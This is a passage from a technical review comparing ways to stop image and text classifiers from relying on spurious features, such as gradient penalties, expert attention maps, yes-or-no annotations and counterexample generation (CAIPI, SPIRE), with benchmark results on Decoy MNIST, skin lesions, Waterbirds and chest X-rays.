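| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | 96 s |
| Input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 492 s |
| Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | 291 s |
| Influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 1,009 s |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | 451 s |
| HINT (reward) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 286 s |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 178 s |
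| No patches in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% | – | – |

All six methods largely corrected the network on Decoy MNIST. On the clothing pictures, only the input-gradient penalty fully restored accuracy to the level of a network trained without patches, and HINT did not help. No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions.

**Wrong-reason scores.** Accuracy doesn't show whether a model's explanations have changed, so Friedrich and colleagues also measured a wrong-reason score, the percentage of the masked region that an attribution map highlights. A pixel counts as highlighted if its attribution exceeds the average over all the maps in the test set. Each cell in the next table gives the scores for input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME, in that order.

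| Method | Decoy MNIST | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1 / 38.7 / 59.8 | 33.2 / 35.2 / 63.6 |
| Input gradients | 0.0 / 13.3 / 32.1 | 16.6 / 27.4 / 58.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 11.9 / 1.5 / 33.3 | 11.9 / 0.9 / 34.7 |
| Influence functions | 2.0 / 15.2 / 37.7 | 17.2 / 28.5 / 58.0 |
| CDEP | 15.0 / 27.8 / 37.9 | 25.5 / 5.4 / 67.4 |
| HINT (reward) | 11.9 / 46.8 / 53.8 | 31.1 / 22.0 / 60.9 |
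| Counterexamples | 7.3 / 14.7 / 36.9 | 32.7 / 36.6 / 61.5 |

The input-gradient and Grad-CAM penalties look best when judged by the explanation they penalise. For example, after the input-gradient penalty, the input gradients on Decoy MNIST no longer highlight the patch, but LIME still highlights about a third of it. This network classifies digits with misleading patches as accurately as a network trained without patches, so LIME's score is probably a false alarm. There is no such check for the skin lesions. A developer should therefore test a correction both by editing the feature and by using a different explanation from the one used in training.

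**Faulty masks.** The next test used incomplete masks, which covered only half of the correct region, and arbitrary masks, which covered a small area containing neither the patch nor the object. Arbitrary masks are a form of placebo feedback (random or deliberately wrong expert input) and should make no difference. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, for correct, incomplete and arbitrary masks, in that order.

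| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | +19.9 / +19.6 / +3.3 | +31.1 / +24.2 / +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM | +18.5 / +9.5 / −4.2 | +20.3 / +12.4 / +7.9 |
| Influence functions | +20.2 / +17.2 / −22.1 | +29.3 / +16.0 / −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 / +17.9 / +17.8 | +18.4 / +16.8 / +12.2 |
| HINT (reward) | +17.7 / +17.7 / +4.1 | −0.1 / +21.0 / −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 / +6.7 / +0.3 | +29.4 / +3.4 / −1.2 |

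CDEP gained 17.8 points on Decoy MNIST from arbitrary masks and 18.2 from correct ones, so nearly all of its improvement there was unrelated to where the patch was. This may be because such a strong penalty ($\lambda$ was 1,000,000) restrains the whole network wherever the mask lies. The input-gradient penalty did much better on this test, since its gain of 3.3 points from arbitrary masks is well within the variation between runs. The influence-function penalty sometimes failed completely with arbitrary masks, probably because training collapsed into guessing.

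Friedrich and colleagues conclude that incomplete masks work nearly as well as correct ones, which is true of the input-gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST. With incomplete masks, however, the Grad-CAM penalty lost about half its benefit and counterexamples lost more. Models still learn the spurious correlation from edited copies that show half of the patch.

With 60,000 training images, the input-gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks to correct the network. Counterexamples needed considerably more.

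**Correcting an already trained model.** In practice, an expert usually finds the fault after training. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained networks for 50 epochs (passes through the data) without correction, then turned on each method. All the methods except CDEP and the influence-function penalty recovered the lost accuracy. With the input-gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before recovering, though they think better tuning would avoid this drop.

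### Conflicting results on skin lesions

Research groups have reached different conclusions about whether these penalties help on the ISIC photographs, where the patches appear in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones.

Rieger and colleagues found the patches automatically by looking for image segments whose colour differed substantially from a typical Caucasian skin tone. They then trained the last layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the F1 score (which balances missed cancers against false alarms; 1 is best) from 0.56 to 0.61. The penalty of Ross and colleagues lowered it to 0.46, but memory limits had forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and try few settings with that penalty. An uncorrected network trained only on images without patches scored 0.59, so most of CDEP's improvement was possible without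 a penalty.

As the table shows, Friedrich and colleagues found no gain in accuracy, even though the wrong-reason scores mostly fell. They also tested the networks on a second set in which every benign image had a patch. The uncorrected network scored 93.0% on this set and 88.4% on the set without patches, a gap of 4.6 points. A successful correction should shrink the gap, but the input-gradient penalty widened it to 6.1 points (94.2% and 88.1%). Benign lesions with patches may be easier to classify for other reasons, so the gap isn't an exact measure of reliance on the patch. Still, the wider gap is a reason to doubt that the penalty corrected the model, even where it lowered the wrong-reason scores.

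Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, measured accuracy separately for benign lesions with patches, benign lesions without them, and malignant lesions. The input-gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered the average over the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. The corrected network's gradients were very stable both inside and outside the masks, which Ghitu and colleagues take as a sign that the network was learning little from any part of the image.

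The studies used different networks, settings and measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the original penalty can do real harm outside simple test cases, and that average accuracy can hide any benefit from the penalty.

### When a small gradient hides a large effect

An input gradient only describes how the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Suppose part of a network responds to a patch only if its shade is above 100. For a patch with a shade of 80, the gradient and the penalty are both zero, but changing the shade to 230 could still change the prediction.

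Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that, for this reason, the earlier penalties work only if the developer also smooths the model strongly, for example with heavy weight decay, which hurts its performance. They instead train the model to keep its output steady when the pixels marked as irrelevant change. They got their best results by combining the two methods.

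Ghitu and colleagues instead penalise the largest gradient that any moderate change to the masked pixels can produce:

$$\max_{\lVert \xi \rVert < \epsilon}\; \lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \rVert_2$$

Here $m$ is the mask, $f$ is the model's output, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\xi$ is a change of size less than $\epsilon$. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for complex networks, so they offer three approximations. The simplest tries random changes and keeps the worst. The second searches for a bad change step by step, as an attacker would. The third calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the gradient for all changes within the range.

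The upper-limit version raised worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST to 94.7%, compared with 85.4% for the original penalty and 22.4% without correction. On the skin lesions, the random version reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.2% and raised the average over the groups from 82.0% to 87.3%. The skin-lesion results are better evidence that a penalty can help on real medical images than the earlier studies offer, although Ghitu and colleagues had masks for less than half of the training images.

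They also found that weight decay may explain some of the improvement that other studies attribute to masks. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of most methods depended heavily on the amount of weight decay and hardly at all on the share of images with masks. Only the upper-limit version worked equally well without weight decay, and it failed when there were no masks. This makes results with few masks harder to interpret, including those from the benchmark, which used a few dozen. But masks clearly mattered in the benchmark, where the input-gradient penalty gained 19.9 points from correct masks and only 1.0 from empty ones.

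Ghitu and colleagues also tested four kinds of mask error. Enlarging a mask did the most damage because it penalised the model for using core features as well. Moving the mask was also harmful, while shrinking it made little difference, so an expert who is unsure where a patch ends is safer drawing the mask too small than too large.

### Does ruling out a wrong reason supply the right one?

After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the model for relying on the patches in the skin-lesion images, one of their attribution maps highlighted the dark corners of a photograph instead. The penalty helped to reveal this second spurious feature, which the researchers had not known about, but the model was still relying on an irrelevant part of the image.

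Tao and Shokri (2025) argue in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that this approach has a basic weakness, because penalising wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach a model the right ones. They add that an expert can point to the right reason more easily than list every possible mistake, and that if the expert already knows about a spurious feature, removing it from the data is simpler and more effective. They also argue that the two parts of the loss can pull the weights in opposite directions and stall training.

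Their own method has the expert mark what is relevant, and alternates between two steps. The first trains the network on the labels as usual. The second hides everything outside the marked region, computes the network's internal features for what remains, and trains one extra layer to make the full image's features resemble those. This step changes only that layer, so it can't alter what the rest of the network has learned from the labels.

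To check which rule the networks had learned, Tao and Shokri trained them on simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads, then tested them on plain triangles and circles. With 50 training drawings, accuracy was 58.7% for labels alone, 61.6% for the penalty of Ross and colleagues, and 77.2% for Tao and Shokri's method. With 1,000 drawings, the figures were 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%. The penalty therefore did little to teach the right rule, but these drawings contained no planted spurious feature for it to rule out. In a separate test with planted squares, Tao and Shokri's method again did best.

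One good reply to the general objection is that rewarding the right reason doesn't rule out the wrong one either. HINT rewarded the network for using the clothing in Decoy Fashion-MNIST, and its accuracy stayed at 58%. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method can't force a model to use only the right reasons. Another reply is that an expert can use a penalty to specify the right reason, by masking everything else. When Ross and colleagues masked all but the corners of their tiny colour images, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with nearly 10,000 without masks.

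*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) compares the two approaches. Its method uses automatically generated masks of meaningful parts, such as a bird's beak and wings. It rewards a model for relying on these parts and penalises it for relying on anything else. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ImageNet models tend to misclassify, a vision transformer scored 16.1% before the correction and 24.1% after it. Without the penalty, the corrected model scored 19.1%, and without the reward it still scored 24.1%. On art and cartoons (ImageNet-R), the reward mattered slightly more. Removing it lowered the score by 2.0 points, while removing the penalty lowered it by 1.2. The penalty had more than twice the reward's weight in the loss, which may partly explain its larger effect on ImageNet-A.

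It therefore makes sense to use both when the expert knows what is relevant and what is not, as Friedrich and colleagues also recommend. If the expert knows only that a patch is irrelevant, a penalty is still useful, but someone has to check what the corrected model relies on instead.

### Larger pretrained models

Many of the experiments above trained small networks from scratch, but Elisha and colleagues applied the penalty of Ross and colleagues to four pretrained image models, using only 1,500 images for the correction. On synthetic images of rotated objects, the penalty raised the accuracy of a standard vision transformer from 40.3% to 44.8%, and that of DINOv2, a model first trained without labels, from 41.1% to 45.7%. Elisha and colleagues' own method reached about 52% on both models. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the penalty changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.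 These tests measure how well a model handles unusual images in general, so they don't show whether the penalty removed a particular spurious feature.

Ghitu and colleagues tested that more directly with BERT, a pretrained language model. They began every positive film review in the training set with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", then inserted one of the two words at random in each test review. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% without correction, 64.7% with the original penalty and 83.0% with the version that searches for bad changes step by step, though results varied a lot between runs. They also fine-tuned ResNet-18, a small pretrained image network, on ImageNet pictures with human-checked masks. The original penalty lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%. The step-by-step version avoided this loss and made the network rely more on core features.

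They did not use the upper-limit version, their strongest on Decoy MNIST, on either of these models. Its limits tend to become too loose to be useful in large networks, and even on small ones its accuracy dropped quickly when they changed the number of layers. All the models in these tests are small by 2026 standards, and the memory that gradient penalties require becomes a bigger obstacle as models grow. CDEP avoids much of this memory use because a developer can freeze the early layers and retrain only the last ones. Anyone who uses CDEP should also run it with arbitrary masks to see whether the expert's masks made any difference.

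## Training a model to match an attention map the expert has drawn or edited

An expert can supply the attention map a model should have, rather than marking what it should ignore, and a developer can train the model to reproduce that map. This works most directly in networks that compute an attention map and use it to make the prediction. Editing the map in such a network can change the prediction immediately, whereas editing a Grad-CAM map has no effect until someone retrains the model.

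### A network that uses its own map

Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, split an ordinary convolutional network in two and added a branch at the split. The result has three parts:

1. **The feature extractor** consists of the early layers. It turns the image into a stack of grids $g_c$, each recording where one kind of feature appears.
2. **The attention branch** turns these into one grid per class. It averages each class's grid to make a preliminary prediction with its own cross-entropy loss, so the grids have to highlight places that help to tell the classes apart. A weighted sum then merges them into a single grid, and a sigmoid function squeezes each cell to between 0 and 1. This is the attention map $M$.
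3. **The perception branch** consists of the remaining layers. It receives the features weighted by the map and makes the final prediction.

The weighting follows one of two rules:

$$g'_c = M \cdot g_c \qquad \text{or} \qquad g'_c = (1 + M)\cdot g_c$$

On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs, a 110-layer network had an error rate of 24.1% without the map, 23.3% with the first rule and 22.8% with the second. Fukui and colleagues preferred the second, which keeps features in low-attention regions from vanishing. The drawback for an expert is that erasing all the attention from a region only lowers its weight to 1, from at most 2, so the network can still use the features there.

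### Editing the map for one prediction

Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019), in *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*, tested the effect of editing the map by hand. They chose this type of network because it has only one map per image. Some other attention networks have a separate map for every feature channel, and these would be very hard to edit by hand.

They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a 152-layer attention branch network had misclassified. For each one, they enlarged the network's attention map from 14 by 14 cells to the size of the photograph, repainted it, shrank it again and passed it to the perception branch. For one photograph, the network had predicted "soccer ball", and moving the attention from the ball to the dog changed the prediction to "Dalmatian".

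The edits corrected 16.8% of the errors, so most errors remained even though the editors knew the right answer. An edit can direct the network's attention to the labeled object when an image contains two objects, but it probably can't help a network that confuses two breeds of terrier. The test included only misclassified images, so it doesn't show how often an edit would make a correct prediction wrong. CHM-Corr++, an interface for bird classification, also lets users redirect a model's attention.

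Zhang, Pan and colleagues, in *Visual Attention Prompted Prediction and Learning*, developed attention prompts, which guide a prediction without an attention branch. A clinician looking at a scan marks some areas as indispensable and others as precluded, and leaves the rest undecided. The system fills in the undecided areas as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random masks. Each keeps the indispensable pixels, hides the precluded ones, and keeps each undecided pixel with a probability of 0.1.
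2. Run the model on the image under each mask and record its confidence in the class.
3. Average the masks, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. A small extra network learns how much more.
4. Multiply the image by this average and make the final prediction.

For images without a prompt, Zhang and colleagues train a second model alongside the prompted one and penalise differences between the two in weights and internal activations.

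With only 100 training images, accuracy on lung nodules rose from 66.4% to 69.5%. With 30 images, accuracy on pancreatic tumours rose from 85.1% to 92.3%. The best competing method, which uses expert maps only during training, scored 68.6% and 89.9%. These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of the prompts, because a prompt gives the model extra information about the image it has to classify. A prompt may even reveal the correct class, since a healthy pancreas has no tumour to mark. The published formula also uses the model's confidence in the image's correct class, which a clinician doesn't know for a new patient.

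### Training on the edited maps

An edit to one map helps with only one image. To make the correction last, Mitsuhara and colleagues fine-tune the network on the edited maps with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{att}} + L_{\text{per}} + \gamma\,\lVert M' - M\rVert_2$$

The first two terms are the cross-entropy losses of the attention and perception branches. The third measures the distance between the edited map $M'$ and the network's current map $M$. If an editor moves full attention from ten cells to ten others, this distance is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, far larger than a typical cross-entropy, so the factor $\gamma$ scales it down. Fine-tuning updates the two branches and leaves the feature extractor unchanged, so the network can learn to weight the extractor's features differently, but the extractor can't learn new ones.

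Mitsuhara and colleagues obtained the target maps in a different way for each of three datasets.

Forty-three people edited 30,917 attention maps of misclassified ImageNet training images from the 100 classes with the worst accuracy. The editing tool showed them the network's top three answers. Fine-tuning lowered the error rate on these classes from 31.16% to 30.88%. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so this is about 14 images out of 5,000. On ten of the classes, the error rate fell by 2.2 percentage points for an 18-layer network and by 0.2 and 0.4 points for two deeper ones.

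For the CUB-200-2010 dataset, people had already marked circles, called bubbles, around the details they used to tell two bird species apart. The researchers turned the density of these circles into a map. Accuracy rose by 4.6 to 7.2 points for networks trained from scratch (for example, from 31.0% to 38.2%), but only by 0.4 to 1.2 points for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

Doctors had outlined the signs of disease in the IDRiD collection of retinal photographs. Training networks to match their attention maps to these outlines raised accuracy from 97.2% to 99.2% for the best network and from 93.1% to 96.8% for the weakest. The collection has only 201 images, so a gain of two percentage points is about four images.

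The comparisons don't include a network fine-tuned for equally long without the edited maps, so extra training may explain some of the improvement. The three tests show that expert maps can improve accuracy, particularly when training data are scarce. None of them involved a known spurious feature, so they don't show that the maps stopped a network from relying on something irrelevant.

### Where the target map comes from

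Editing 30,917 maps for a gain of 0.28 points is poor value, so it matters how cheaply an expert can supply a target.

| Input | What the person does | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand edit | Repaints the model's own map | Coarse (14 by 14 cells) | One edit per image |
| Segmentation mask | Traces the object | Exact outline, but all parts count equally | High by hand, lower with automatic tools |
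| Bounding box | Draws a rectangle | Includes some background | Lower than tracing |
| Eye tracking | Looks at the image while judging it | Shows which parts got more attention, but noisy | Special equipment |
| Yes-or-no answer | Judges the model's own map | No new location | One question per image |

More precise input doesn't always train a better model. *VISER* (Dowling, Piland and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of target map for detecting fake irises, such as printed photographs and glass eyes, shown to an iris scanner. The researchers trained the same network with the same type of loss and changed only the target map. Each time, they left one of seven types of attack or abnormal eye out of the training data and tested the network on it, with 12 runs per type.

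A network trained without target maps missed an average of 77.8% of the unfamiliar attacks at a threshold that rejected 1% of real irises. Segmentation masks raised the miss rate by 1.2 percentage points, and hand annotations raised it by 1.1 to 2.5 points, depending on how much the researchers blurred them. All four versions of the eye-tracking maps lowered it by 8.2 to 10.6 points. The best version used only the gaze recorded while people formed a first impression, with isolated fixations removed as noise.

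Dowling and colleagues suggest that people look at subtle details they would not think to mark. The hand annotators also had to highlight five regions, which may have been too many or too few. A mask that outlines the iris doesn't show which part of it looks fake.

The advantage of eye tracking is uncertain, however. The best version still missed 67% of attacks. It missed far fewer printouts (19% instead of 55%) but more printouts of eyes with patterned contact lenses (39% instead of 23%), though this increase wasn't statistically significant. The dataset had only 198 real irises. Another control with shuffled fixations would help show whether it mattered where people looked.

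### Yes-or-no answers

*Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024) uses yes-or-no answers instead of hand-drawn targets. People see a training image with the model's Grad-CAM map and answer a question such as "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" Two people judge each map, and the method ignores maps on which they disagree. Across three datasets, 5,893 online workers took part.

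If $M$ is the original model's map and $M'$ is the map of the model in training, the loss adds one of two terms for each image:

$$\text{yes: } \sum M'(1 - M) \qquad\qquad \text{no: } \sum M' M$$

After a "yes", training penalizes attention outside the area the model originally highlighted. After a "no", it penalizes attention inside that area but doesn't specify where the attention should be instead.

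On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 28.4% to 72.3%, and to 76.0% when the researchers also removed neurons that people had judged irrelevant. Training for longer without any answers lowered it to 22.5%. The "yes" answers helped more than the "no" answers, reaching 67.4% on their own compared with 46.6%. About 500 annotated images, a tenth of the training set, were enough to reach 69.7%. The same answers improved a different type of network, ConvNeXt, from 66.2% to 76.7%, so a developer doesn't have to collect new answers for every model.

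Methods with more detailed annotations did worse. Training with bounding boxes reached 66.4%, and using Ross and colleagues' penalty with exact masks reached 54.0%. Lee and colleagues think this is because a mask contains only zeros and ones, while a model's map varies smoothly, so the two can never match exactly. A map the model has already produced is an easier target.

The approach depends on the original model getting some maps right. If a model relied on the background in nearly every image, there would be few "yes" answers to learn from. Group DRO does better than this approach on Waterbirds, but it needs a background label for every training image. Yes-or-no answers are useful when the spurious feature is unlabelled but the object is easy for people to recognise.

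### CAMAL: rewarding attention inside the mask

Many image datasets now come with segmentation masks, and tools such as Meta's SAM 3 make new ones cheaper. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, use them as targets for Grad-CAM maps. For a map $H$ with values from 0 to 1 and a mask $M$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, they compute the mean attention inside the mask ($\alpha$) and outside it ($\beta$):

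$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij} H_{ij} M_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} M_{ij}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_{ij} H_{ij}(1 - M_{ij})}{\sum_{ij}(1 - M_{ij})}$$

The training loss is the usual cross-entropy plus $\lambda(\beta - \alpha)$, averaged over the images in a batch.

Suppose the object covers 20 of a map's 100 cells. A map that fully highlights ten cells on the object and ten off it has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.125$, so $\beta - \alpha = -0.375$. A map that highlights exactly the object scores $-1$, and a blank map scores 0. Some earlier methods penalised only attention outside the object, which gives the perfect map and the blank one the same penalty, because $\beta$ is zero for both.

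**The batch trick.** Grad-CAM needs the gradient of each image's class score with respect to that image's own features. Computing these one at a time takes a backward pass per image, or 32 extra passes for a batch of 32. Hundal and colleagues add up the scores of the whole batch and make a single backward pass from the total. If $y_b$ is the score of image $b$ and $A_{b'}$ are the features of image $b'$, then

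$$\frac{\partial}{\partial A_{b'}} \sum_b y_b = \frac{\partial y_{b'}}{\partial A_{b'}}$$

because one image's score doesn't depend on another image's features, so all the other terms are zero. The result is the same as with separate passes. The trick would fail if a later layer mixed information between images, as batch normalisation does during training. Attention training added 5% or less to the training time of a small ResNet and 30% to 73% for the other networks. It adds nothing once the model is in use.

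Hundal and colleagues trained six networks on each of three datasets (breast ultrasound, pet breeds and flowers), 18 settings in total. They compared CAMAL with ordinary training and with training on targets derived from CLIP. Some earlier methods use CLIP targets because these don't require human masks. They measured the overlap between map and mask by intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The table shows the range across the six networks.

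| Training | Ultrasound: overlap | Ultrasound: accuracy | Pets: overlap | Pets: accuracy | Flowers: overlap | Flowers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMAL | 34–43% | 82–90% | 67–80% | 78–94% | 69–81% | 92–99% |
| CLIP targets | 2–3% | 76–90% | 3–5% | 73–94% | 5–13% | 90–99% |

Despite the large difference in overlap, CAMAL was more accurate than training with CLIP targets in only 9 of the 18 settings. Six of those nine used ResNet or ConvNeXt. Averaged over all 18, CAMAL was about one percentage point more accurate.

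### Why better maps may not mean better predictions

CAMAL was more accurate than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 settings, but the CLIP targets also beat ordinary training in 13, even though they led to maps that barely overlapped the object. The two comparisons used separate runs, so the counts are only roughly comparable. Still, the CLIP targets worked rather like placebo feedback, and their success suggests that much of the improvement in accuracy doesn't depend on pointing the model at the right place. Almost any extra loss term may restrain a network enough to reduce overfitting.

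A second possibility is that the masks did correct the models but the tests couldn't show it. The training and test images came from the same collections, which can hide a model's reliance on the background. Lee and colleagues found a large benefit from correcting the attention map on Waterbirds, where the test set breaks the link between bird and background.

Low overlap isn't always a fault. A model that recognises a breed by its ears alone would score low even though it relies on a core feature. Hundal and colleagues want models to consider the whole object, but they acknowledge that researchers disagree about this.

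The model may also have learned to produce a better map without changing what it relies on. Grad-CAM maps are computed from a late layer, where each cell can already contain information from a wide area of the image, so a network could use the background while its map highlights the object. To test whether the maps matter to the prediction, Hundal and colleagues blacked out pixels in order of their attention. Confidence fell faster with CAMAL, and the area under the curve was 39% lower than with the CLIP targets and 14% lower than with ordinary training. This is some evidence that the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction, but blacking out the object would lower the confidence of any model that uses it, even one that also uses the background.

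Hundal and colleagues conclude that attention training mainly improves the maps and raises accuracy more modestly. In agents playing a video game, it also made overlap much better but did not significantly improve scores. Editing the spurious feature is therefore still the better test of whether a correction worked.

### Medical images

Research on chest X-rays shows the same gap. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained four networks to detect 14 abnormalities in 15,000 X-rays, using boxes drawn by radiologists. Because one X-ray can show several abnormalities, they computed a separate Grad-CAM map for each and compared it only with that abnormality's boxes. The loss is the share of the map's strongest values that fall outside those boxes.

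CAMAL rewards a map for filling the marked area, but this loss doesn't. A box around a lesion also contains healthy tissue, and a model trained to fill the box would learn to attend to that tissue too. This loss is therefore safer for rough boxes, while CAMAL's approach suits accurate outlines.

| Network | Share of attention inside the boxes | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 14.0% → 62.5% | 0.690 → 0.692 |
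| ViT-B/16 | 5.2% → 55.1% | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.0% → 40.3% | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 9.5% → 57.0% | 0.683 → 0.699 |

The maps improved greatly, but the F1 score barely changed for one network, rose for two and fell for another. Faruqui and Dubey trained each network only once per setting, so these small differences could be due to chance. They also caution that they judged the networks with Grad-CAM, the same explanation method they had used in training.

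Expert regions may help more when there are few labelled images. Wang, Uddin and Santosh (2026), in *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis*, trained a network that classifies a scan by comparing it with the average of a few examples from each class. They rewarded overlap between the network's Grad-CAM maps and regions marked by radiologists. The network reached 92% accuracy on brain scans and 76% and 62% on two sets of chest X-rays, each higher than the same method achieved without the regions. They also chose training images by combining the model's uncertainty with the mismatch between its map and the expert's region. With 680 images, this gave 76% accuracy, compared with 57% for images chosen at random. But measuring the mismatch requires the expert's region for every candidate image, so this way of choosing images suits collections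 that experts have already annotated and doesn't reduce their annotation work.

Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, combined expert masks with a training term that needs no expert and pushes the attention maps for different diseases apart. Over five runs on X-rays from 3,578 patients, the combination detected 69.7% of cases of atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), compared with 64.9% and 63.8% for two other methods. The masks don't account for all of this improvement, because the added term also had a strong effect.

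Clinicians tend to like the resulting maps. In a blind test in *Dwarf* (Luo, Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues, 2024), two clinicians preferred the maps of a model trained on expert annotations to those of a model without that training, one in 15 of 20 cases and the other in 18. They judged how accurate and focused the maps looked, not what the model relied on.

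## Correcting a model with counterexamples

An expert's correction can also become new training data. The developer alters copies of training examples to break the link between the spurious feature and the label, then retrains the model on these counterexamples and the original data. The loss and the network architecture stay the same, so this method works with any type of model. People can write counterexamples for text by hand, but a program has to make them for images.

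### CAIPI: altered copies with the same label

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, an early version of their 2019 paper, introduced a method called CAIPI. (The name is short for caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because the explanations come from LIME.) CAIPI shows the expert an example, the model's prediction and an explanation. The expert's task depends on what is wrong:

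- If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the expert does nothing.
- If the prediction is wrong, the expert supplies the correct label.
- If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the expert marks the words or image regions that should not have mattered.

For each marked component, CAIPI adds $c$ copies of the example to the training set. Every copy keeps the label, but the marked component gets a random value, a fixed alternative, or the value it has in another example of the same class. The last option won't help if the component has the same value in every example of the class.

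The earlier logistic example shows why this works. The weights (1, 3) and (4, 0) fit the input (1, 1) equally well, because both give a logit of 4. Suppose the expert marks the second feature as irrelevant, and CAIPI adds the copy (1, −1) with the same label. On this copy, the model with weights (1, 3) gives a logit of −2, which is a probability of 12% and a cross-entropy of about 2.1. The model with weights (4, 0) gives a logit of 4 and a cross-entropy of 0.018, so ordinary training now favours it.

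On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, Teso and Kersting's uncorrected network reached 48% accuracy. Adding one copy of every training image, with the pixels in its decoy patch randomised, raised accuracy to 82%. Adding more copies raised it above the 85% reached with the input-gradient penalty. The corrections came from a program that was given the exact location of each patch, so a person's less exact marks would probably help less.

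The model must also be able to learn the intended rule. Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI on the tiny colour images that Ross and colleagues designed to fit two rules. When the classifier favoured using few features, the counterexamples steered it towards whichever rule the simulated expert wanted. They had little effect on a similar classifier that spreads its weight over many features.

CAIPI can only teach a model that a component is irrelevant, which is a mistake if the component matters a little. *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) lets the expert specify how much it matters. Suppose a house sold for 300,000 and the expert thinks the garage accounts for 20,000 of that. The method adds a copy of the house without a garage, priced at 280,000. For a purely spurious feature, the right amount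 is zero, and the method adds the same copies as CAIPI.

### SPIRE: adding and removing objects

Altering a feature can create a new spurious correlation. In COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with hand-outlined objects, most tennis rackets appear with a person. If a developer covered the people with grey boxes only in pictures of rackets, a model could learn to predict a racket from a grey box.

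Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, designed SPIRE to avoid this. The method first measures how much a model relies on one object to detect another. When they hid the people in pictures that also contained a racket, the model's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time. The model detected 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without them. An expert only has to decide whether a pattern like this is acceptable.

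SPIRE then adds and removes objects until the presence of a person no longer helps predict a racket. The table uses an example with 200 images to compare SPIRE with an earlier method that removes one of the two objects at random.

| Image contains | Original | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
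| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

To get these numbers, SPIRE makes 160 new images. From the pictures with both objects, it makes 40 by removing the person and 40 by removing the racket. From the pictures with neither, it makes 40 by adding a racket and 40 by adding a person. A racket therefore appears in half of the images with an object removed and in half of those with an object added, so traces of the editing don't predict the label. After random removal, by contrast, a person is still more common in pictures with a racket (62%) than in those without one (33%).

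If the two objects rarely appear together, SPIRE can still balance the groups, but the traces left by editing then predict the label, because every image with an added object contains a racket and no image with a removed object does. When both objects are rare, full balance could require a hundred times more edited images than real ones in some groups, so SPIRE adds just enough to make the two objects independent.

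On the full COCO dataset, Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the model's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Some of these patterns would have been hard to find by counting how often objects appear together. For example, the model relied on people to detect toothbrushes, although people are no more common in pictures with toothbrushes than in other pictures. It also treated the presence of a cat as evidence that a picture did not contain a tie.

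They corrected all 29 patterns together by retraining the model's last layer. They tested the result only on unedited photographs, weighted so that the spurious object did not help the model. The gains were modest. Average precision, which combines how many objects a model finds with how often it is right, rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on these weighted data but fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on the original mix. The accuracy gap between pictures with and without the spurious object shrank by 14.2% where the main object was present and by 28.1% where it was absent.

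SPIRE did much better on a single strong pattern. A model that distinguished runways from streets relied on aeroplanes. Correcting the model raised its average precision from 48.9 to 83.2 on balanced data, but lowered it by 2.2 points on the original mix. SPIRE could not balance the editing traces here, because adding or removing an aeroplane doesn't turn a street into a runway.

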